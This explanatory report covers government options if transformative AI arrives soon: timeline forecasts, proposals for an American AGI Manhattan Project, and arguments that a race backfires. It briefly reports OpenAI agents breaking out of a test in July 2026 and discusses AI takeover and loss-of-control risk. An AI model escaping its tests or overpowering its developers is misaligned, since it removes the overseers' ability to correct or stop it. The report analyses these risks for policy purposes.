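# State strategies when transformative AI is expected soon

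## The decision governments face when transformative AI seems close

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The term doesn't specify what kind of system would have this effect. Two related terms describe ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive work, though authors set the threshold in different places. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly all such work. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general.) People with "short timelines" expect transformative AI within roughly one to five years.

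*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how such AI might arrive, notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If they are roughly right, governments have very little time to choose between options as different as a state-funded race to build the technology, like the Manhattan Project, and a treaty to stop anyone building it. But if the predictions are wrong, acting on them could waste money, alarm rival states or fix bad rules in place for decades.

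### Why progress might speed up

Most forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon rest on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Human researchers now think of the ideas, write the code and run the experiments that make each generation of AI better than the last. If AI systems take over a growing share of that work, each improvement in AI would speed up the research that produces the next, and several years of progress could fit into one. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor with no human help.

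Experts disagree about whether the loop would run that fast. Experiments need compute (the computing power to train and run models), so a laboratory with a million AI researchers might not have enough chips to run all their experiments. Researchers also could not agree on what a measured ability to automate AI research would imply for the wider world, so METR (2025), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts. They surveyed eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction.

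The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They found that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it.

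These numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the findings harder to check but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

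Researchers still ran the work and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave those answers little weight, but the gap between twelve and two still illustrates that a company does not become twelve times faster when its staff write code twelve times faster, because other steps take as long as before.

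### How far the forecasts disagree

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to bring its forecasts forward sharply. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which matters to a government deciding whether to impose one.

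This revision was fast. In January 2026 the median forecast of Eli Lifland, the lead author, for expert-beating AI was 2035, which was later than the 2033 he had forecast half a year before. In August the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in its 2027 scenario. Three months later Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI itself had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. This careful group moved its expectations by years largely because of one report on one company, with most of the key evidence blacked out. It warned that it had published in haste and might have made modelling errors.

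A much larger panel is at the other end of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts give a 25% chance that it happens before about 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance overall by 2039.

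The two groups' forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. An AI could excel at AI research while lagging in law or accountancy, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself prove the panel wrong. But the groups also disagree about broader capabilities. The other group sees roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, while the panel sees a one in five chance of meeting its own, no more demanding standard by 2039.

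The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR's visit to Anthropic, and one of its shorter-range forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, measured by the time a human expert would need. On 8 May, with more than seven months left in the year, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most groups had underestimated progress when he scored forecasts against eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much too little progress and AI experts somewhat too little, while company leaders had predicted slightly too much.

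Metaculus, a public forecasting site, falls between these groups. In a copy of its question list from late October 2026, about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The criteria listed on Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try to expose the machine. The forecast for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

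Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, is close to the early end of that range. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. Ten months earlier he had said five to ten. By AGI he means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) notes that he has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, which is a reason to discount that language slightly.

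Ramez Naam, a sceptic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messy. He cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the length of real tasks AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular extrapolations implied. His evidence and METR's can both be correct, since METR measured well-defined tasks at Anthropic, and Naam has almost no data from that company. However, the two sets of evidence support different predictions about what happens next.

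A government cannot rely on any one group of experts to determine whether transformative AI is close. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of forecaster, concludes that none is especially reliable and that their forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

### The timing problem

Laws take years because a legislature has to draft and pass them, an agency has to hire people who understand the subject, and courts have to hear the challenges. Governments also struggle to reverse what they have done. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls them "stickier" than companies and would rather they keep their options open than commit early to particular rules or projects. Hassabis, too, holds that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." But if governments wait, clear evidence may come too late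 for them to act on it.

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, has described facing this dilemma. He had been advocating measures that a government would not regret whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2040: independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies. He concluded that these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems came in late 2026 or 2027. Yet he worried about making "short-timeline-contingent policy bets", measures that help only if the technology is close. For instance, campaigners could dramatise a specific misuse of AI to get politicians to act, but those politicians may stop listening if the misuse does not occur.

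An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a government can create a licensing authority for the largest AI training runs, and the authority needs three years to become ready. The government can start now, or wait three years for better evidence and start then. If transformative AI arrives between year three and year six, only the early start helps, and it averts a loss of 40 units. If AI arrives before year three, the authority isn't ready in either case. If it arrives after year six, the late start would have done just as well. In both of those cases, starting early causes a loss of 10 units through wasted money, delays to useful work and rules written for a technology that has since changed.

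Suppose a short forecast gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving before year three, 40% in the middle window, and 30% later. Starting now then has an expected gain of 0.4 × 40 = 16 and an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, for a net gain of 10. Under a long forecast, with chances of 5%, 10% and 85%, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 9, so the government should wait. Starting now breaks even when the chance of arrival in the middle window is 20%.

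Suppose someone expects AI very soon and puts 80% on its arriving before year three, 10% on the window and 10% on later. The sum is minus 5, the same as for the person with the long forecast. A slow measure is a poor response to a very short timeline, so anyone who takes 2027 seriously needs measures that work within months.

Whether to start early depends on the stakes as much as on the forecast dates. If the loss averted by an early start rises from 40 to 400, the break-even chance falls from 20% to about 2.4%, and even the long forecast supports starting early. If instead the loss from a mistaken early start rises from 10 to 40, the break-even chance rises to 50%, and even the short forecast no longer supports it. A premature testing institute causes little loss. A crash programme (a large, urgent state effort to build AGI before a rival does) could cause far more if, as some models of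 races imply, it pushes rivals to hurry and cut their safety work.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Because of this uncertainty, he rejects any plan that assumes there will be more time than that, and any plan with no fallback if the decisive events come later. Few measures meet both requirements alone, which is a reason to combine fast, reversible steps with slower ones.

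### What a strategy has to weigh

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names four dangers. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Misuse means that people use AI to do catastrophic harm, for example with biological weapons. Great powers could also go to war over AI or with its help. The fourth danger is lock-in, above all a concentration of power so complete that an authoritarian regime could make itself permanent.

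Experts disagree most deeply about how likely the first of these is. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In his November 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he compared the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test to the early course of such a takeover. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because a takeover might not kill everyone and Christiano's figure assumes that developers take little care. Forecasters also have no incentive to predict extinction correctly, since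 they would not be alive to receive a reward.

Reducing one danger can increase another. If a government gathers all advanced AI under its own control, terrorists are less likely to misuse it, but seizing power becomes easier. The strategy a person prefers therefore depends largely on which danger they fear most, and Karnofsky has described two outlooks that follow from this.

People with the caution outlook believe an intense race could leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems develop dangerous goals or because people rush to entrench their own power. They want trust between the major powers, common safety standards, monitoring, and less investment in speeding up AI. People with the competition outlook care most about who develops transformative AI first, since the leader may make the crucial decisions for everyone. They want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries,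 and often a tougher foreign policy.

An action that looks vital under one outlook can look reckless under the other. Karnofsky sees merit in both but fears that governments will overrate competition by default. He suggests, among other things, better intelligence on AI abroad, which would serve either outlook. A government needs to know if a rival is close, and it also needs to know if none is, so that it doesn't race unnecessarily. Security is a further weak point of the competition outlook, because a lead gives a country very little time if a rival can copy it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

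### One map of the options

Barnett and Scher sort the possible futures into four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and at some point do so, perhaps for decades. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, progress is slow because states threaten to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each scenario as follows.

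| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they openly favour the first row. They want governments to build the ability to halt now, and argue that even people who doubt a halt is necessary should want it to be possible. They concede that it would be hard to build, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. Someone who thinks AI systems are easier to control than the authors think would lower the two "High" entries in the first column. The National Project and Light-Touch would then look less reckless, though the risk of war would remain. The map also has no separate row for a joint international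 project to build AI, or for a slowdown arranged among companies.

Barnett and Scher expect governments to move away from Light-Touch as they grasp the military and economic value of AI. Metaculus forecasters seem less sure that this will happen before AGI is built. They give an 87% chance that the first AGI will come from a group within a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will come from a government project. Only about a hundred people answered each question, and a private company could still be working under close state direction when it builds AGI.

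## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-known call for the American state to take the lead came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The commission can only advise, and it has a reputation for being hawkish. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

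### What the Commission asked for

The commissioners defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to common usage. But they added that these systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most researchers would call superintelligence. Developers might meet the first standard years before the second, so it isn't clear which kind of system Congress would be paying for.

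The proposal included two specific actions. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, so it is hard for an agency to promise that it will still be buying in year four. A company with a multiyear contract can borrow and build on the strength of that promise.

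The second was a "DX rating", which the secretary of defense would assign to items in the AI ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the US government put its orders ahead of other customers'. An American supplier must generally accept a rated order and deliver it on time, even if this delays other orders. DX is the higher of two grades, so DX orders take precedence over lower-rated and commercial orders. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, which extends the priority to parts and materials.

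Suppose a factory can make 100 large transformers a year and has sold them all to ordinary customers. If a DX order for 40 arrives, the factory fills that order first, and 40 of the transformers it had already sold arrive late. The rating doesn't increase the number of transformers made. It also doesn't directly bind factories abroad, including the Taiwanese ones that make most of the advanced chips AI needs.

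The Commission has since put its public emphasis elsewhere. The public text of the ten leading recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) includes no AGI programme. One of the ten, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so it could deal with AGI. The commissioners publicly asked for technology to track exported AI chips, and for a rule that would let foreign customers rent the most powerful chips over the cloud but not buy them. They also proposed an ambitious national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, for quantum computing rather than AGI.

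The USCC published its 2026 report on 18 November with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the report's focus as AI, chips and data security. The listed topics for the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include "the AI tech stack" and the use of data as an asset, but AGI has no separate entry. Michael Kuiken, who had first proposed the AGI project to his fellow commissioners, was vice chair by then. In August 2026 he called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an account of a Reuters story by the Chinese outlet 观察者网.

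### Aschenbrenner's forecast of "The Project"

The idea was already circulating in Silicon Valley. Five months before the Commission reported, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government AGI project in "IV. The Project", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected shocking jumps in AI capabilities in 2025 and 2026, which would gradually persuade scientists, executives and officials that AGI was close. The first frightening demonstrations would follow, such as AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. Officials might also discover that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading laboratories. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and one would be under way by 2028 at the latest. He expected AI to be rapidly automating AI research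 by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

He expected the government to deal with the companies roughly as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, perhaps through a joint venture between cloud providers, AI developers and the state. He doubted that it would nationalise them outright. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Allied democracies would join, much as Britain pooled its atomic work with America's during the Second World War.

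Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, that the project will happen whether people like it or not. He also calls the project the only sane option, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* describes him as both predicting it and calling for it. The prediction and the recommendation need separate support, because a good argument that a government will do something doesn't show that it should. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that the government would run the project competently.

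His case for inevitability rests largely on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. Both cases show that a frightened government can move fast after a long delay, but not what it will do. The Covid response consisted largely of closing things down, so a government alarmed by AI might try to stop the technology.

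*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to this kind of forecast, gives precedents on the other side. Every weapons factory needs electricity, and electricity made its owners far more powerful than their rivals, yet private firms developed and spread it, and governments were mostly customers. The same was true of steel and explosives. The disagreement is about whether superintelligence would resemble these technologies or the bomb, and it can't be settled by listing precedents.

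The Project had not started by November 2026, although the period Aschenbrenner forecast for it had begun. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, which was arguably a demonstration of roughly the kind he predicted. Companies have also provided huge sums, though Congress has not. But those companies still build the leading models separately, and the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, is not a merged effort to build superintelligence. His forecast period runs until 2028.

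### Why supporters want the state involved

Supporters put the most emphasis on the risk of theft. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could protect its model weights if China's intelligence services made stealing them their top priority. He wants the American government to physically guard the data centres, vet and monitor researchers, and have them work in secure rooms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of how such a project might work, says that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories already. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but if it is right, an American lead would be worth little. The investigation warns that a national project would also be hard to secure.

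This argument supports state help with security much more directly than it supports a state-funded race to build AGI. Neither of the two actions the Commission listed concerns security. Congress could pay for guards, vetting and hardened data centres without paying anyone to build AGI faster. It could also fund the race but neglect security, in which case there would be more for thieves to take.

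The second argument for a government project is electricity. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, called energy a significant bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centres, according to XM's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo by the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), puts China's electricity generation in 2022 at about 8,950 terawatt-hours, roughly twice the American total. The think tank proposed building an AGI cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits come quickly and military engineers could help with construction. A government can offer things here that money can't buy, but it could also speed up permits for private companies without running its own project.

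The urgency comes from the belief that being first to AGI matters enormously. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. Kuiken also considers it critical for the United States to be the "first mover". If they are right, getting there a year earlier could be worth almost any sum. But the case for wartime measures is weaker if the country in second place can catch up or defend itself, because a year's lead is then worth much less.

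### Several projects, or an Apollo programme

Supporters of a national effort disagree about what to build. The SCSP memo recommends several "moonshots" in parallel, because AGI "is not a pure hardware game" and the country could afford more than one. The president's AI adviser would oversee the Washington cluster and a general would run it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the programme that sped Covid vaccines into production. A six-month steering committee would report directly to the president, and a national infrastructure bank would offer cheap loans and guarantees to attract private capital. The think tank also wanted options for attacking hostile AGI systems, and left the government to clarify whether to nationalise anything.

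Parallel projects would reduce the chance that the whole country relies on a method that fails. But they would also divide the computing power that a single project could gather, and each would be another target for spies. Aschenbrenner wants to use every available chip in one project, so he and the think tank mean quite different things by a "Manhattan Project".

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, dislike the name "Manhattan Project". *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the Apollo programme is a better model. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was secret, run by the army and aimed at a single weapon, Apollo was public and civilian, and it produced guidance and propulsion technology that both industry and the military could use.

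They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful almost everywhere, and call the idea of a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. If so, a country would gain most by spreading AI through its schools, hospitals, firms and armed forces, even if somebody else invented part of it. That needs public trust, which they think a secret military project would destroy. They cite nuclear power as a warning. It caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years, they say, yet people associated it with the bomb and its adoption slowed dramatically.

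They would pay for AI education, help for small businesses, research into methods that companies neglect, safety and security work, shared data, and a large expansion of electricity generation, especially nuclear power. They also want careful diplomacy with China, partly because they doubt that America would win a contest of giant construction projects. They say China adds about five times as much power generation each year as the United States and is good at building quickly.

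Theft is a problem for the Apollo approach too. Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive AI models from theft, but they think attempts to lock up knowledge about AGI will probably fail. Someone who expects the leading system to confer military dominance within months won't accept that much leakage. Calling the programme peaceful may not reassure Beijing much either, since Apollo was itself a race against a rival superpower. Kuiken sees less contrast between the two approaches, because he regards the Manhattan Project, the space race and Apollo all as contracts with industry to reach an objective.

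### How large the programme could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a programme could build. Berg and Ho wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and they neither recommend nor predict a project. They assume that the US government starts one, pools the private sector's computing resources and spends at the peak rate of an earlier giant project. They also assume ample political support, so they consider only the physical limits.

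Berg and Ho propose spending about $244 billion a year for three years. That is 0.8% of American GDP in 2025, the same share that NASA took at the height of Apollo. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. (Chessen and Martell put both programmes at roughly 0.4%.)

About 80% of the money buys hardware, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. Spending $244 billion a year for three years therefore buys as much computing power as 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion, or roughly $780 billion, would at first-year prices, when a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second. The project then runs all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the rate. The training run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations (FLOP) in total.

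They check this estimate with a second method. They extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and assume the project gets most of those chips, which gives it the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. They calculate that these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 falls between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about 500 times that of the largest training run when they wrote. The first estimate alone is closer to 6,000 times GPT-4's compute.

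The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think a determined government could obtain it. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use its emergency powers to direct equipment and electricity to the project. But the 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low. It is based partly on the same assumption of 40% utilisation, and a chip running at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed can still draw most of its full power. If the estimate reduced power in proportion to utilisation, the real need could be as high as 18 gigawatts, about twice the planned gas capacity.

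Berg and Ho conclude that the project would bring a run of this size forward by around two years. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might prompt the project and cut off its chips at the same time, and that they don't account for how a sudden surge in demand would push up prices. They also note that engineers would have to try intermediate sizes to find out what breaks before attempting a run hundreds of times larger than any before it, and that money does little to shorten this process.

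### What a state would add to private spending

By mid-2026, private companies had far exceeded the budget that looked enormous a year earlier. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' investment plans. The table compares them with the historical peaks, using the size of the economy implied by Berg and Ho's figures.

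| Spending | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to 2025 | about $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo, scaled to 2025 | about $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four US companies, planned for 2026 | about $725 billion | about 2.4% |

Together, the four companies planned to spend three times the imagined programme's annual budget. Their average, about $181 billion each, is well above the Manhattan Project's peak. These figures somewhat overstate what could go into a single training run, because capital spending also covers warehouses, data centres abroad and chips used to serve customers. Even so, a shortage of money is no longer a good reason for a state programme, unless private investors lose confidence.

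Even in 2025, the $244 billion was roughly what the trend in Nvidia's sales implied that American companies would spend on hardware anyway. The imagined government mostly gathers this hardware in one place. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year, half of the total gain. A government could pool the hardware only by merging the laboratories or commandeering their chips, a far bigger step than signing contracts with them.

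The DX rating would also have less effect than it seems. If it applied only to the project's orders, the project would get its chips and transformers early and every other AI company would get them late. If it covered the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem", as the Commission's wording suggests, AI companies would gain priority over other industries but not over one another. Those industries include electricity utilities, which need the same transformers to supply AI companies.

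A state has powers that companies lack. It can open military land, override some planning delays, and use its intelligence services to protect laboratories. It can also pay for work that earns no profit, such as safety research or defences against AI-enabled attacks. It could do much of this without a race to AGI, and none of it requires spending on the scale of the Apollo programme.

### Objections to the recommendation, and the commissioners' replies

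Critics immediately said that the Commission had produced very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Commission's own research partly supports them. The USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, describes heavy Chinese investment in AI for economic growth and military use, with "mixed success", in its key findings. It puts the United States ahead in computing power and AI models, and the United States and its partners ahead in advanced chips. The key findings do not identify a Chinese crash programme for AGI.

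The wording of Chinese policy adds to the doubt. Luong (2026), an analyst at the Commission, explains in *Two Loops* that Chinese documents use a term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" for AI with broad abilities, which need not match a human's. She describes a strategy of cheap, open models and rapid adoption in factories, and leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or was forced into it by a chip shortage. Spending gives little sign of a race either. Bloomberg Intelligence put 2025 AI investment by China's major cloud providers below $40 billion, against at least $350 billion for the four American firms, although Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion.

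Helberg said flatly that China was racing towards AGI, and supporters of the proposal do have some evidence for this. The SCSP memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI, while the United States had no named national programme. But an institute that wants to build AGI is very different from a state that has put its economy behind the attempt, and America has several private companies with the same ambition and far more chips.

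Kuiken replied that the United States should not wait for proof. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He had a recent example in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a model close to the best American ones. Governments sometimes have to act before they have proof, but his argument would justify a programme whatever the evidence showed, since finding no Chinese project would only mean that the surprise was still to come. It is a better argument for Karnofsky's much cheaper suggestion of improving intelligence on AI abroad.

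A second complaint was that nobody had explained what the programme would be. The recommendation does not specify who would run it, which companies would take part, who would own the result or what the government could compel anyone to do. These choices determine whether the proposal means a large purchasing budget or something close to nationalisation. Asked about this, Kuiken said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch." Congress would therefore be voting for the goal and the money before anyone had settled what powers the government would have.

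The commissioners also said little about safety. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way". He did not address whether anyone could control AGI, which was the question. When asked whether a race called for more regulation, Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he wasn't worried about that yet and would be more concerned if America were complacent while China surged ahead. Neither commissioner addressed the possibility that racing would make an accident more likely.

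The programme also has no clear test of success. Kuiken called it a "strategic North Star", which implies a direction rather than an endpoint. The Manhattan Project had to produce a working bomb, and Apollo had to put a man on the moon. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI that surpasses the sharpest minds "at every task", and forecasters can't agree on even an easier definition. The Commission was more precise a year later, when it set a quantum goal with a date and three fields of application. Without a test, officials could declare success early to claim the credit, or keep asking for money because some task always remained. They would also have no agreed point at which to slow down and check that the system was safe.

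## The argument that a crash programme defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further than the Commission's critics by arguing that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also expect the race to go badly. They reason from the beliefs of people who favour a race, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or that nobody could control it.

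### What someone must believe to want a race

Some believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to overpower all rivals. This would require military capability to improve very suddenly, because otherwise other states would see what was coming and either keep up or interfere. Superintelligence would also have to overcome existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons, because the United States, for example, could not overpower a country that could still destroy American cities.

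The other belief is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. If China saw nothing special in superintelligence, it would not be hurrying to build it, and the United States would have nobody to race. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and do not seek dominance for its own sake. This matches the usual argument for an American project, which presents the project as self-defence.

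Their argument is about superintelligence, not human-level AGI. They accept that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it, a view Chessen and Martell share. In that case, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. So the argument applies to the Commission's proposal only if the commissioners meant superintelligence.

### The dangers that follow

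If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States would prefer to keep the war limited. If, as the racers assume, nobody could deter the owner of the finished system, the rival would have to act early. Katzke and Futerman note that American writers have given Beijing grounds for alarm. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

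The argument covers three ways the United States might avoid provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers, and Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. China might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race, but that requires a close race, in which neither side has time to be careful.

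Better protection against theft, one of the main reasons for involving the state, makes this problem worse. If China can't keep pace by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

This part of the argument shows that an attack is possible, but not that it is likely. Attacking a nuclear power also threatens the attacker's survival, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. A government that is behind might prefer to spend more, steal more and hope that the American project fails.

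They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they think it would be both more harmful and more likely if the racers' beliefs are true. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it. If superintelligence is decisive because its abilities jump suddenly, its developers will have very little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker models still work. Competition would also push developers to move staff and computing power away from safety research.

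Even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could end American democracy. The few people controlling it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country as the United States would have over China, so a coup would be much easier. A hurried, secret project would also give the public little say in how its leaders used that power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same dangers of war, dictatorship at home and misaligned AI. It criticises Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable consequences.

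Katzke and Futerman describe the three dangers as successive barriers, and a country has to get past all of them to "win". If the chance of getting past each barrier were 80%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of getting past all three would be about 51%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Supporters of a race could accept all of this and reply that the race is unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead, in which each country prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other.

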